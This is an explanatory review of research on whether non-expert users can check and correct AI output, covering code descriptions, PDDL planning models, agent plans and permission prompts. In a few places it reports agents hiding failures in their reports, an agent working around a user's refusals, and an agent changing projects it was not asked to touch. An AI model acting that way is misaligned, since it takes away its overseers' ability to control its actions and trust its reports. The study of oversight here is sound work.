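# Can non-expert users reliably supervise AI systems?

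## How a non-expert checks and corrects a model's output

Many AI systems now write programs, analyse data or operate a computer for people who could not do the work themselves. Users supervise these systems by checking the output, accepting or rejecting it, and correcting it where needed, usually in ordinary language. A non-expert (or lay) user lacks the technical knowledge to produce the output or inspect it directly, but may know a great deal about the subject it is used for.

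*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) describes a task in which a sales manager at a TV company asks a language model to choose the best way of predicting sales from 27 weeks of data. The model writes and runs a program, but the manager sees only a plain-language description of its methods and results. According to this description, the program compared linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It kept back a fifth of the data for testing, and the random forest had the lower "mean squared error", about 133,936,095.

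That number is nearly useless on its own because it is an average of squared errors. Its square root, roughly 11,600, indicates roughly how large the typical error is in the units of the sales data, but the text contains neither the root nor an ordinary week's sales for comparison. A manager without statistical training could still ask whether the figure is good or bad. Someone with training might add that a fifth of 27 weeks is five or six weeks, which is little data for choosing between two techniques. The program in Virk and Liu's illustration also calls a function that does not exist, which a reader could not discover from the description. The marketing and sales professionals in their study often missed even flaws that were visible in the text.

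### Who the non-experts are

Some non-experts cannot program. Others are beginners who have taken a course or done a few small projects. Others are professionals who know the subject but not the technique, such as a marketing director who knows what drives sales but not how to test a forecasting model. The groups overlap, since the marketing director cannot program either, but they differ in which errors they might notice. The director may notice that a forecast ignores the holidays, while a beginner may find a line of code suspicious without knowing that holidays matter.

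Survey labels for these groups are not stable. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who write software by prompting a model, and used their self-reports to sort them into non-developers, novices and professional developers. Of the 96 who gave two self-reports, about four weeks apart, 25 changed category, 17 of them to novice, the middle category. Findings about "novices" therefore probably describe a mixed group.

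The same survey suggests that lay users already have a general suspicion of AI. All the groups rated the quality of AI-written code similarly and recognised that it can look right but behave wrongly. However, they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professional developers reported always checking the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. These are self-reports, but they make it doubtful that lay users learn anything new from a notice saying "AI can make mistakes".

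### Four steps, any of which can fail

Supervision of the forecast takes four steps. The system describes its output, the user notices an error, the user writes a correction, and the model applies it. The chance that an error ends up fixed is then a product:

P(fixed) = P(error visible in what is shown) × P(noticed, given visible) × P(correction accurate, given noticed) × P(model applies it, given accurate)

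Each factor is conditional on success at the previous step, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for human oversight in general: error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, the overseer's ability to identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The formula splits intervention into two factors because a user can write a good correction that the model then misapplies.

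An error is fixed only if every step succeeds, so the share of errors fixed cannot exceed the success rate of the weakest step. If the four steps had success rates of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 (invented values), the user and the model together would fix about 22% of errors. Perfecting the three strong steps would raise that only to 30%, while doubling the success rate of the weak one would raise it to 44%.

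In the forecast case, the first factor is zero for the made-up function name. It is also zero for many silent defects, which are errors that produce no crash, failed test or other visible sign. Agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, can make errors harder to catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents whose reports conceal failures, and "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention. This fatigue lowers the second factor. The paper also argues that AI products urge users to double-check but give them almost no means of doing so.

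The third factor depends on what the user writes. A manager who replies that the error figure "looks far too high" has noticed a real problem but misdiagnosed it, since nobody can tell from the text whether the figure is high. A better correction would ask for the average miss in units sold per week, next to the average weekly sales. Even then, the model might reword the description without changing the program. The feedback interface, meaning what the user sees of the output and how they can respond to it, therefore affects every step.

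The formula doesn't account for luck. A user who just asks again may get a working program without noticing a specific error, and Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers rely on re-prompting instead of debugging more than professionals do. The formula also ignores the possibility that a correction will break a part of the program that worked.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The case for lay supervision usually rests on the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike called this a very general principle in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), noting for example that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), Jason Wei writes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether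 it works.

The premise holds there because what the user wants appears on the screen and the user already knows what it should look like. But this lets the user check only what is on the screen. For example, a visitor can post a photo without learning how safely the site stores passwords.

The premise fails for the sales forecast. Wei says that for some data-processing programs, following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own. A programmer can still check such a program by spending that time, but a manager who could never have written it cannot. Leike himself notes that buyers of nutritional supplements have a similar problem. Testing what is in the pills takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and the market is full of poor products.

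The formal argument that checking a solution is easier than finding one is weaker than it looks. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. But NP, by definition, includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

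A non-expert can avoid having to settle hard cases by rejecting any output that isn't clearly right and asking for a simpler version. This works for people who can tell when they have understood something. But a fluent description of a flawed program may well seem clear, and then the user has no reason to reject it.

Extra help can restore the checker's advantage. Wei notes that test cases or an answer key prepared beforehand make checking quick even when reading the code is tedious. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that people find it much easier to confirm a bug that a second model points out than to find it themselves. Neither claim shows that a non-expert can check a model's output without such help.

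### The false approval rate

To measure how well someone checks a model's output, researchers need outputs they already know are wrong. The false approval rate, f, is the share of those wrong outputs that the user accepts as right. Papers use different names for this rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "false alarm rate" for the probability of accepting incorrect advice and "hit rate" for the probability of accepting correct advice, counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Researchers who define the task as detecting errors call a false approval a "miss".

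A false approval rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the accepted outputs are wrong. That share also depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of outputs that are right and t the share of right outputs that the user accepts. Then

P(wrong | accepted) = (1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pt]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is right 90% of the time, and that a user accepts 95% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the user accepts 855 of the 900 right ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones. About 6.6% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 10% if the user had accepted everything. If the model is right 99% of the time and the user's acceptance rates stay the same, about 0.6% of the accepted outputs are wrong, compared with 1% if the user had accepted everything. The user now accepts about a tenth as many wrong outputs, entirely because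 the model improved.

Checking multiplies the odds that an accepted output is wrong by f/t, where f is the share of wrong outputs the user accepts (the false approval rate) and t is the share of correct outputs the user accepts. A user who rejects half of all outputs at random has an f of 0.50, which looks better than 0.60, but t is also 0.50, so the accepted outputs are wrong exactly as often as before. A false approval rate therefore means little without t. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to make the same distinction between sensitivity (how well a person tells errors from sound outputs) and response bias (how readily the person reports an error). A stern warning might change only the bias, lowering both f and t.

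| Invented case | p | t | f | Wrong among accepted | Wrong if unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly good model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.6% | 10% |
| Better model, same user | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.6% | 1% |
| User who rejects at random | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 10% |
| Better model, less alert user | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9% | 1% |

The last row matters because f probably changes as models improve, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that students who judged images of blood cells missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, on average, when these made up a tenth of the images. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. Majority votes did not solve the problem when cancerous cells were rare, because if each person is more likely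 than not to miss a target, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it. Judging cell images is a different task from reading about a forecast, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

Time may have the same effect. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of still missing an error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If κ is five minutes, f = 0.60 corresponds to about two and a half minutes of checking. In the model, users who think errors are rare stop sooner. A person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value lets through ten times as many errors as a person who knows the true rate, provided both still find checking worthwhile. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so it did not test this prediction on people. The model also assumes that anyone who looks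 long enough will find every error, but a manager could study the description of the forecast for a week without finding the made-up function name.

### Over-reliance, and approval as training data

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Over-reliance is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. In the formula, a low t represents the opposite failure, under-reliance.

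For lay users, it is more useful to define over-reliance more narrowly, as accepting an output when the evidence available to the user should have led them to reject it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code despite having the expertise to know better, which clearly fits this definition. The manager who approves a program whose only flaw is in the hidden code is not over-relying on the model in this sense, although both cases count towards the false approval rate.

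If users reject a wrong output exactly when they notice an error in it, the share of wrong outputs they approve is f = 1 − P(visible) × P(noticed, given visible). An f of 0.60 can arise because every error is visible and users notice 40% of them, or because half are visible and users notice 80% of those. In the first case, more careful reading could help, at least where users know enough to recognise the error. In the second, even a perfect reader would approve half of the wrong outputs, so the interface has to make more errors visible.

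The discussion so far concerns a person who checks an output in order to use it. People also rate outputs so that developers can train models on their approval, and a mistaken rating can then affect the model's later outputs. The manager who accepts a bad forecast orders too many televisions and may find out within weeks. A rater may never learn how the answer turned out, and training on the rating can favour the kinds of errors people tend to approve. In that case p and f no longer describe a fixed model and a fixed user, because the model's errors change in response to the user's judgement. A single click can both accept an output for use and rate it for training. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers may treat a tired user's quick approvals as evidence of success when they retrain a system.

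## Correcting a planner's model of the world in plain language

Research on automated planning gives an unusually clear example of how people might supervise a technical system in ordinary language. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. It works from a domain model, a formal list of the available actions, with the conditions each one needs and the changes it causes. Writing these models by hand takes expertise and a lot of time. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them instead, and proposed that users who cannot read the formal language could correct the models in English.

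### How a domain model describes an action

The standard language for domain models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One of the domains in the experiment is a household robot that can, among other things, mash food in a blender. A simplified version of that action looks like this:

```
(:action mash
  :parameters   (?x - food ?b - blender)
  :precondition (and (sliced ?x) (in ?x ?b))
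  :effect       (mashed ?x))
```

The parameters ?x and ?b stand for any piece of food and any blender. The preconditions are that the food is sliced and inside the blender, and the robot can mash the food only if both are true. The effect is that the food is mashed. The planner treats everything else as unchanged, so if the robot could pick up the banana before mashing it, it still can in the planner's model.

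That assumption is wrong because a gripper can't pick up purée, and GPT-4 made this mistake. Adding a second effect, `(not (pickupable ?x))`, fixes it. Without it, the planner may tell the robot to mash a banana, pick it up and put it on a plate. This plan is valid according to the domain model, but a classical planner's guarantee that its plans work holds only where the model is right.

### From English to PDDL and back

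In Guan and colleagues' system, someone first describes the domain and each action in a few English sentences. GPT-4 then writes the PDDL for one action at a time. It keeps a list of the predicates it has created (true-or-false statements such as "sliced") so that later actions can reuse them, and it has to define each new one in English. The system goes through all the actions twice, because GPT-4 may leave out the requirement that a cupboard be open before the robot takes something from it if it hasn't yet written the action for opening cupboards.

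A syntax checker catches formal mistakes in the PDDL. To help the user catch other mistakes, a language model translates the PDDL into English, using the definitions of the predicates and parameters. For the mashing action, a user might read that the food must be sliced and in the blender, and that it is mashed afterwards. The user might then point out that the description omits an effect, which is that the food can no longer be picked up. The system adds this correction to the conversation in which GPT-4 wrote the action, and GPT-4 writes a new version that includes the effect. Once the planner's model of the world is ready, GPT-4 translates the user's request into a formal goal and a classical planner searches for a plan.

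The user never sees any PDDL, so they depend on the translation to show what is wrong and on their own imagination to notice what it leaves out.

### What the 2023 experiment measured

The experiment covered 41 actions in three domains. GPT-4 made 59 errors, while GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than 350. Of GPT-4's errors, 53 were in the household domain, two were in a logistics domain where trucks and planes carry packages, and four were in a domain about changing tyres. Three were syntax errors and 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-4 needed 59 feedback messages to fix the 56 factual errors. The person had to send one of the three extra messages to repeat an objection, and the other two to correct new errors GPT-4 had introduced.

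Guan and colleagues then used the corrected models for 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks, with these success rates:

| Method | Household | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, and a validator with the corrected model reports errors | 48% | 33% |
| Classical planner with the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

The classical planner failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. These results date from May 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest because language models have become much better at planning and formal languages, but it still matters who found the errors.

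The annotators were graduate students with expertise in PDDL. They annotated the PDDL itself, and many of their messages use its vocabulary, as in "?f needs not be pickupable". The experiment therefore tested only the last of the four steps in supervision, in which the model applies an accurate correction, and GPT-4 did well on it. According to the paper's abstract, language models can translate PDDL into English for users without a background in it and turn their feedback into corrections. Models could do both even if such users rarely found an error.

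### Why a missing condition is hard to notice

A wrong condition is easier to spot than a missing one because it is written down. For example, GPT-4's first model for wiping furniture required the furniture to have a flat surface, and a reader who thinks of a bathtub will see the problem. To find a missing condition, the reader has to ask what else each action might need or change, with no obvious point at which to stop.

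The two kinds of error also tend to show up differently in use. An unnecessary condition blocks plans, so the planner finds no solution or takes an odd detour, which gives the user a reason to investigate. A missing condition permits plans that should be impossible, so the planner returns a plan as usual and the error may stay hidden until the robot tries to carry it out. A missing effect can either block plans or permit bad ones. Leaving out that mashing makes food mashed rules out any plan for mashed banana, while leaving out that mashed food is hard to pick up allows a bad plan.

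The English translation can hide errors in the planner's model. In the logistics domain, GPT-4 labelled one parameter of the flying action "the departure location (airport) in the origin city", and gave the destination a similar label. But the preconditions didn't require either place to be an airport, so the planner could send a plane from any location in one city to any location in another. A translation based on the labels would mention airports and look correct.

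The action for heating food in a pan had the same flaw. The labels mentioned a pan and a stove burner, but the conditions would have allowed a bowl on a dining table. In the annotated models that Guan and colleagues published, at least eight of the 56 factual errors follow this pattern, including both errors in the logistics domain. Knowing about kitchens or airports wouldn't reliably help a reader catch these errors, because the English may already contain the condition the reader would have asked for. A better translation could distinguish the conditions that the PDDL enforces from those that only the labels suggest.

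### Whether correcting the model is easier than correcting its plans

Guan and colleagues give two arguments for having users correct the domain model. The first is that it is no more demanding than correcting plans, since anyone who checks a plan must keep the same conditions and consequences in mind. The second is that a correction to the model is permanent, while users who correct plans may have to repeat the same objection.

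The first argument is doubtful. A plan raises only the questions that matter in one situation. If the plan has the robot mash a banana and then pick it up, the user has to picture a single mashed banana. If the user sees only the mashing action, nothing suggests that picking things up is relevant.

An older robotics study supports this. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments*, Liang, Pellier and colleagues (2018) asked 11 people, six of whom had experience only with office software, to teach a robot to move a block by guiding its arm. They then saw the preconditions and effects that the robot had supposedly learned. All 11 approved them, and when asked for improvements, nobody pointed out that the action applied only to red blocks or that it did not require the destination to be empty. After watching the robot fail in each of these ways, everyone identified the missing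 condition.

Their approval was understandable, because the action model was adequate for the one case they had seen. But a user who reviews a domain model before anyone has used it is in much the same position. Almost half of the participants also expected the robot to account for an occupied destination, although its action model contained no such condition, apparently because they filled the gap with their own common sense. The study was small and the researchers simulated parts of the system, so the exact proportions mean little, but the change after each failure is striking.

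In an appendix, Guan and colleagues concede that they do not expect users to catch every factual error by reading, because users may become aware of some constraints only when they see a plan. If the planner finds no plan, they suggest asking the user for one that should work and then locating the first step that the model does not allow. If the planner produces a bad plan, the user can point to the actions that caused the failure. They also warn that a person might certify an incorrect model by mistake.

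The second argument, that corrections last, is stronger. Reviewing a draft also saves time for people who can edit PDDL directly. *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that correcting a sample of GPT-4's models by hand took minutes, compared with hours for writing one from scratch. However, errors that the user approves also last. The household model contained 51 factual errors. If a user had a 90% chance of noticing each one, which is generous, and these chances were independent, about five errors would remain on average, and the probability of a fully correct model would be 0.9^51, or about 0.5%. Any later plan that used one of the faulty actions could go wrong.

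It therefore seems better to let users react to plans and failures, and to store their corrections in the domain model. The corrections would still be permanent, but users would not have to foresee every problem. However, some failures are too serious to wait for, so users would need to see those in a simulation first.

### What lay users do with formal models

The most relevant evidence on reading comes from a study of a different formal language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag. The rules appeared as logical formulas, decision trees or English text. The participants, 49 of whom were unfamiliar with formal methods, had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game.

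On average, participants judged 45% of the rule sets correctly. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve rule sets, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That strategy would also fail to catch a missing precondition in PDDL, because a model that permits bad plans normally permits the good ones too.

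Participants preferred the English text, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. The text translated the symbols line by line, so a more fluent translation by a modern language model might work better, or it might only feel clearer. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, which suggests that feeling they understood was a poor guide to whether they did. Those familiar with formal methods scored higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

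Lay users do much better when they can see that something has gone wrong. In the main study of *iRoPro* (2021), a system for teaching a robot PDDL actions, 21 people created and repaired action models through a graphical interface. Eight had no programming experience and seven had only taken a programming course. Some tasks required them to add a missing condition, for example that a position must be clear before the robot puts something there. Twenty of the 21 completed all tasks.

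The interface helped participants a lot. They had a short introduction to planning, knew what the robot was supposed to do, and could choose from a small set of conditions. They also saw the plan their model produced and kept changing the model until the plan was right. This is good evidence that people with little training can repair a small domain model. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have noticed the missing conditions without seeing a faulty plan.

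Most participants in the study by Liang and colleagues had trouble stating the missing condition in the form the planner needed. Instead of "zone A is empty", they said that the robot should not put the block on zone A if the zone was occupied. A language model can easily translate the second wording into the first. So the approach of Guan and colleagues probably removes a real obstacle for lay users, but they face that obstacle only after they have noticed the error.

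### Systems that learn from users' feedback

Some newer systems use language models and let users correct them during a task. In *VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023), 12 people tried to teach a program to make onion soup in a video game. The program used GPT models to interpret each instruction and asked the user to confirm or correct the interpretation. Users approved between 81% and 97% of the interpretations, depending on the type of decision and the model. Nine of the 12 got the program to cook and deliver the soup.

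These participants were not lay users in the relevant sense, since all of them had at least "a lot" of programming experience. They also taught sequences of steps, without preconditions or effects. The researchers counted any interpretation the user approved as a success, even if it was wrong. Many participants found the constant requests for confirmation tedious, which makes mistaken approvals more likely.

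*InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns a PDDL model from the feedback of "human non-experts". The robot proposes an action, and the user says whether it is possible and, if not, why (for instance, because the plate is too large for the gripper). This format suits lay users because each question concerns one action in one situation. Each training run took 17 to 55 pieces of feedback, and the resulting models solved 73% of the hardest simulated tasks.

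But the tests did not establish how well non-experts can give this feedback. The researchers had ChatGPT write three alternative phrasings of each message to imitate the varied language of lay users, and the robot handled all of them. However, these were all rewordings of correct feedback, and a real user might approve an impossible action or give the wrong reason for rejecting it.

Showing people the plan may not be enough either. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), participants set goals for a robot, and some could see the resulting plan in a visualiser. Those who could rated the system somewhat more useful and satisfying, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants more familiar with robots produced better plans. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) gave each of 131 online participants explanations of a planner from either fixed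 templates or a language model. The sample included only people who finished, reached at least one solvable step and used the explanations, so the results don't measure how often lay users get stuck.

Some requests from lay users cannot be expressed in the formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half of them by people who had no experience with PDDL and had not seen the domain models. Half of the 90 goals cannot be expressed in PDDL, but the researchers chose that split deliberately, so it does not show how common such goals are. A user who objects to a plan may be asking for something that no edit to the domain model can provide, and a good interface would have to make that clear.

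### Replacing the expert with automatic feedback

More recent work tries to find the errors automatically. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, also start with English descriptions and have a language model write the PDDL. They then generate two kinds of feedback:

- Plan feedback comes from plans that are known to work. If the new domain model rejects one of them, a message tells the language model which step failed or which goal the plan did not reach.
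- Landmark feedback comes from sets of actions of which every valid plan must include at least one. If the new domain model allows a plan that includes none of them, a message names the actions.

Plan feedback is good at finding conditions that are too strict. It will usually miss conditions that are absent from the model, because a model with too few restrictions still accepts every plan that works. Landmark feedback can find some of these missing conditions, since a model without them often allows the planner to skip a necessary step.

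The system can pass on one message at random, or it can search. In a search, it tries several messages, keeps the domain model that results from each, and continues from the most promising one. The researchers score the final model against a correct one with a measure adapted from *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024), called heuristic domain equivalence (HDE):

HDE = ½ × (share of the correct model's plans that work in the new model + share of the new model's plans that work in the correct model)

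Suppose the new model accepts every plan from the correct model, but four of its own ten plans involve picking up mashed food. The first share is 100%, the second is 60%, and the score is 80%. A user who tested only plans they knew to be good would see the model accept them all and would miss the four bad plans.

With GPT-5 mini, the average score across eight domains rose from 54% without feedback to 71% with both kinds of feedback and search. The number of perfect models rose from 17 to 34 out of 160, with at least one in every domain. Search did not help consistently, and random landmark feedback alone also reached 71%. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, so current models may well need less help.

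Giving this feedback still requires knowing the right answer. The researchers derived the plans and landmarks from a correct domain model they already had, and a user with such a model would not need a new one. But a lay user might supply some of the same information. Someone who cooks could say that any plan for a banana purée has to include mashing the banana, without knowing how the domain model represents food. Oswald and colleagues suggest that the success of simple landmark feedback could make PDDL more accessible to non-experts, but they list user studies with non-experts as future work.

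## Approving an agent's plan and checking its record of actions

Before an AI agent starts, its user may see a plan in ordinary language, but rarely a formal domain model like those in Guan and colleagues' experiment. Afterwards, the user may see an action record, meaning the agent's log of steps, summaries and screenshots. Some agents also stop to ask for permission. Users can catch a misunderstanding in the plan before the agent acts on it, and can use the record to find problems that nobody could have foreseen when the agent wrote the plan.

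### Editing a plan before the agent acts

The most detailed evidence on plan approval comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment in which 248 online participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six everyday tasks. The tasks were simulated and involved no real money. For each task, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

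The researchers varied the user's involvement in planning and in execution separately. About half of the participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps of the plan, while the others had to accept it unchanged. About half could also approve, correct or replace each action, while the others had the agent carry out the plan on its own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. Most adults could do the tasks without technical training, so these participants are reasonably close to lay users, although they rated their experience with language models at 3.6 out of 5 on average.

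The three tasks that people in a pilot study had judged riskier all had flawed plans, while the three low-risk tasks all had correct ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. The table below gives the researchers' ratings of the plans, from 1 to 5, and the share of runs that ended with a correct result. The ratings after editing cover only the two groups that could edit the plans.

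| Task | Plan rating, original → after editing | Correct: no involvement | Correct: user edits plan | Correct: user checks actions | Correct: user does both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 2.0 → 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 → 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 → 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 → 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
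| Flights | 5.0 → 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 → 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 → 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped with only one task, the currency exchange. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan listed both under one main step. The agent performed one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step in two fixed this, but few people did it. People who could check the actions but not edit the plan never succeeded, because they couldn't add the missing transaction.

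Editing did the most damage to the alarm plan, which was already correct. The plan worked 95% of the time without edits and 75% of the time when participants could edit it before the agent ran it alone. Editing also lowered the average rating of the other two correct plans and of the TV repair plan. He and colleagues do not identify the harmful edits. But participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details the agent needed.

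Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was right, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A user who compared the itinerary with the request could correct it, and the success rate rose from 6%, but only to 23%.

Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably affected the outcome. People who did both succeeded in 56% of runs, compared with 54% under full automation. Their success rate was 58% in a second analysis, but that analysis excludes cases where editing made the plan worse, so it overstates the users' success.

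### Whether people trusted the right plans

The body of the paper describes how convincing plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong. So when the abstract says users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible, "mistrust" seems to mean misplaced trust rather than too much suspicion.

The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone saw the same plans, so their answers give a false approval rate. On average, about 87% of these participants trusted the three flawed plans, and about 87% trusted the three correct ones. In the notation used earlier, f and t were equal, so a participant's trust did not help identify the flawed plans. Letting participants edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan about half of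 the time.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how badly people judged, because a flawed plan did not always fail. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, yet it led to the right result in 78% of the automatic runs, so trusting it was often reasonable. The Japan plan counted as correct even though it nearly always ended badly. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never worked without an edit, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

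The flaws were also hard to spot with everyday knowledge. The currency plan mentioned both transactions in plain English, and its only fault was listing them as a single step. A tutorial had explained why this mattered, so approving the plan counts as over-reliance, but the rule is easy to forget. The repair plan ended by notifying the user, which sounds sensible, but the agent had no suitable action for that step. In the run the researchers published, it submitted the repair request twice. As with the airport labels in GPT-4's domain models, the program did not do what the English described. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. In the currency task, the user would then have seen a single purchase of euros next to a step that mentioned two transactions.

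Being able to edit the plan made people less confident in the planning, and checking actions made them less confident in the execution. People who did both also reported a heavier mental load. This involvement did not improve people's judgements. If it had, their lower confidence might have been a good sign. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had carried out the task correctly.

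GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current agent would make few of these mistakes, so users would have fewer bad plans to catch. But the experiment gives no evidence that they would catch a larger share of them.

### Getting people to question a plan

One way to make people read a plan more critically is to ask them about it before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

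The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Adding the what-if questions brought no further benefit, though participants found the what-if questions more helpful. People's preferences among plans may also be a poor guide to what helps them, since the plans they prefer are not always the most useful.

Questions about assumptions may work because they give the reader something definite to look for. They might help less with a plan whose flaw lies in how the software carries it out, because spotting that flaw may take more than the ordinary reading skills people use to judge a written draft.

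The way an interface presents a plan also affects how often people intervene. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a dedicated viewer for coding agents' plans with the plan mode built into the agent. Participants made 83 interventions with the viewer and 54 with the built-in mode, over the same number of revision rounds. Fourteen participants spent longer on the plan with the viewer, and two with the built-in mode. The alarm task showed that more intervention is not necessarily better.

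### Permission prompts

A plan describes an agent's work in general terms, and the agent may do things that the plan doesn't mention. Permission prompts partly address this by having the user approve an action, such as deleting a file, just before it happens.

The most direct evidence on lay users comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model reviewed the actions. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

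Users who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than users who decided case by case, by about 20 percentage points. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in total, users had personally approved 133.

Each person in this group had four rules, so there must have been 35 people, who together faced 245 unrequested actions. About 60% of those actions went through. The figure for the people who decided case by case was therefore about 40%. This is a false approval rate for lay users under fairly favourable conditions, since the prompts described each action in plain language.

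Some of those approvals may have been sensible. A user may welcome an action they did not ask for, and nobody in a simulation loses real money or messages. It is unclear why the people with rules, who saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, approved more. Perhaps having written rules made them feel the system was already protecting them, but Yan compared whole designs and did not test this.

Professionals do not always read prompts closely either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, and 42% sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue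 or too much information.

These are self-reports, and people may not know when their attention slips. In a formative study with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe reduced oversight but might not recognise it as it happened. The survey also provides no direct evidence about lay users. They might skim less than professionals, but they would understand less of a prompt that contains a technical command.

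Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That number alone is hard to interpret, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if that share of the prompts were harmless.

Practitioners seem to focus on the requests that matter. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if the prompt makes the consequences clear. The researchers recommend that prompts also state whether the user can undo the action.

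Permissions control what an agent can access, but the user still has to check whether it did what they wanted. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

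### Checking the record afterwards

According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents finish the whole task before the user inspects the result. Salerno and colleagues note that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm steps along the way, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

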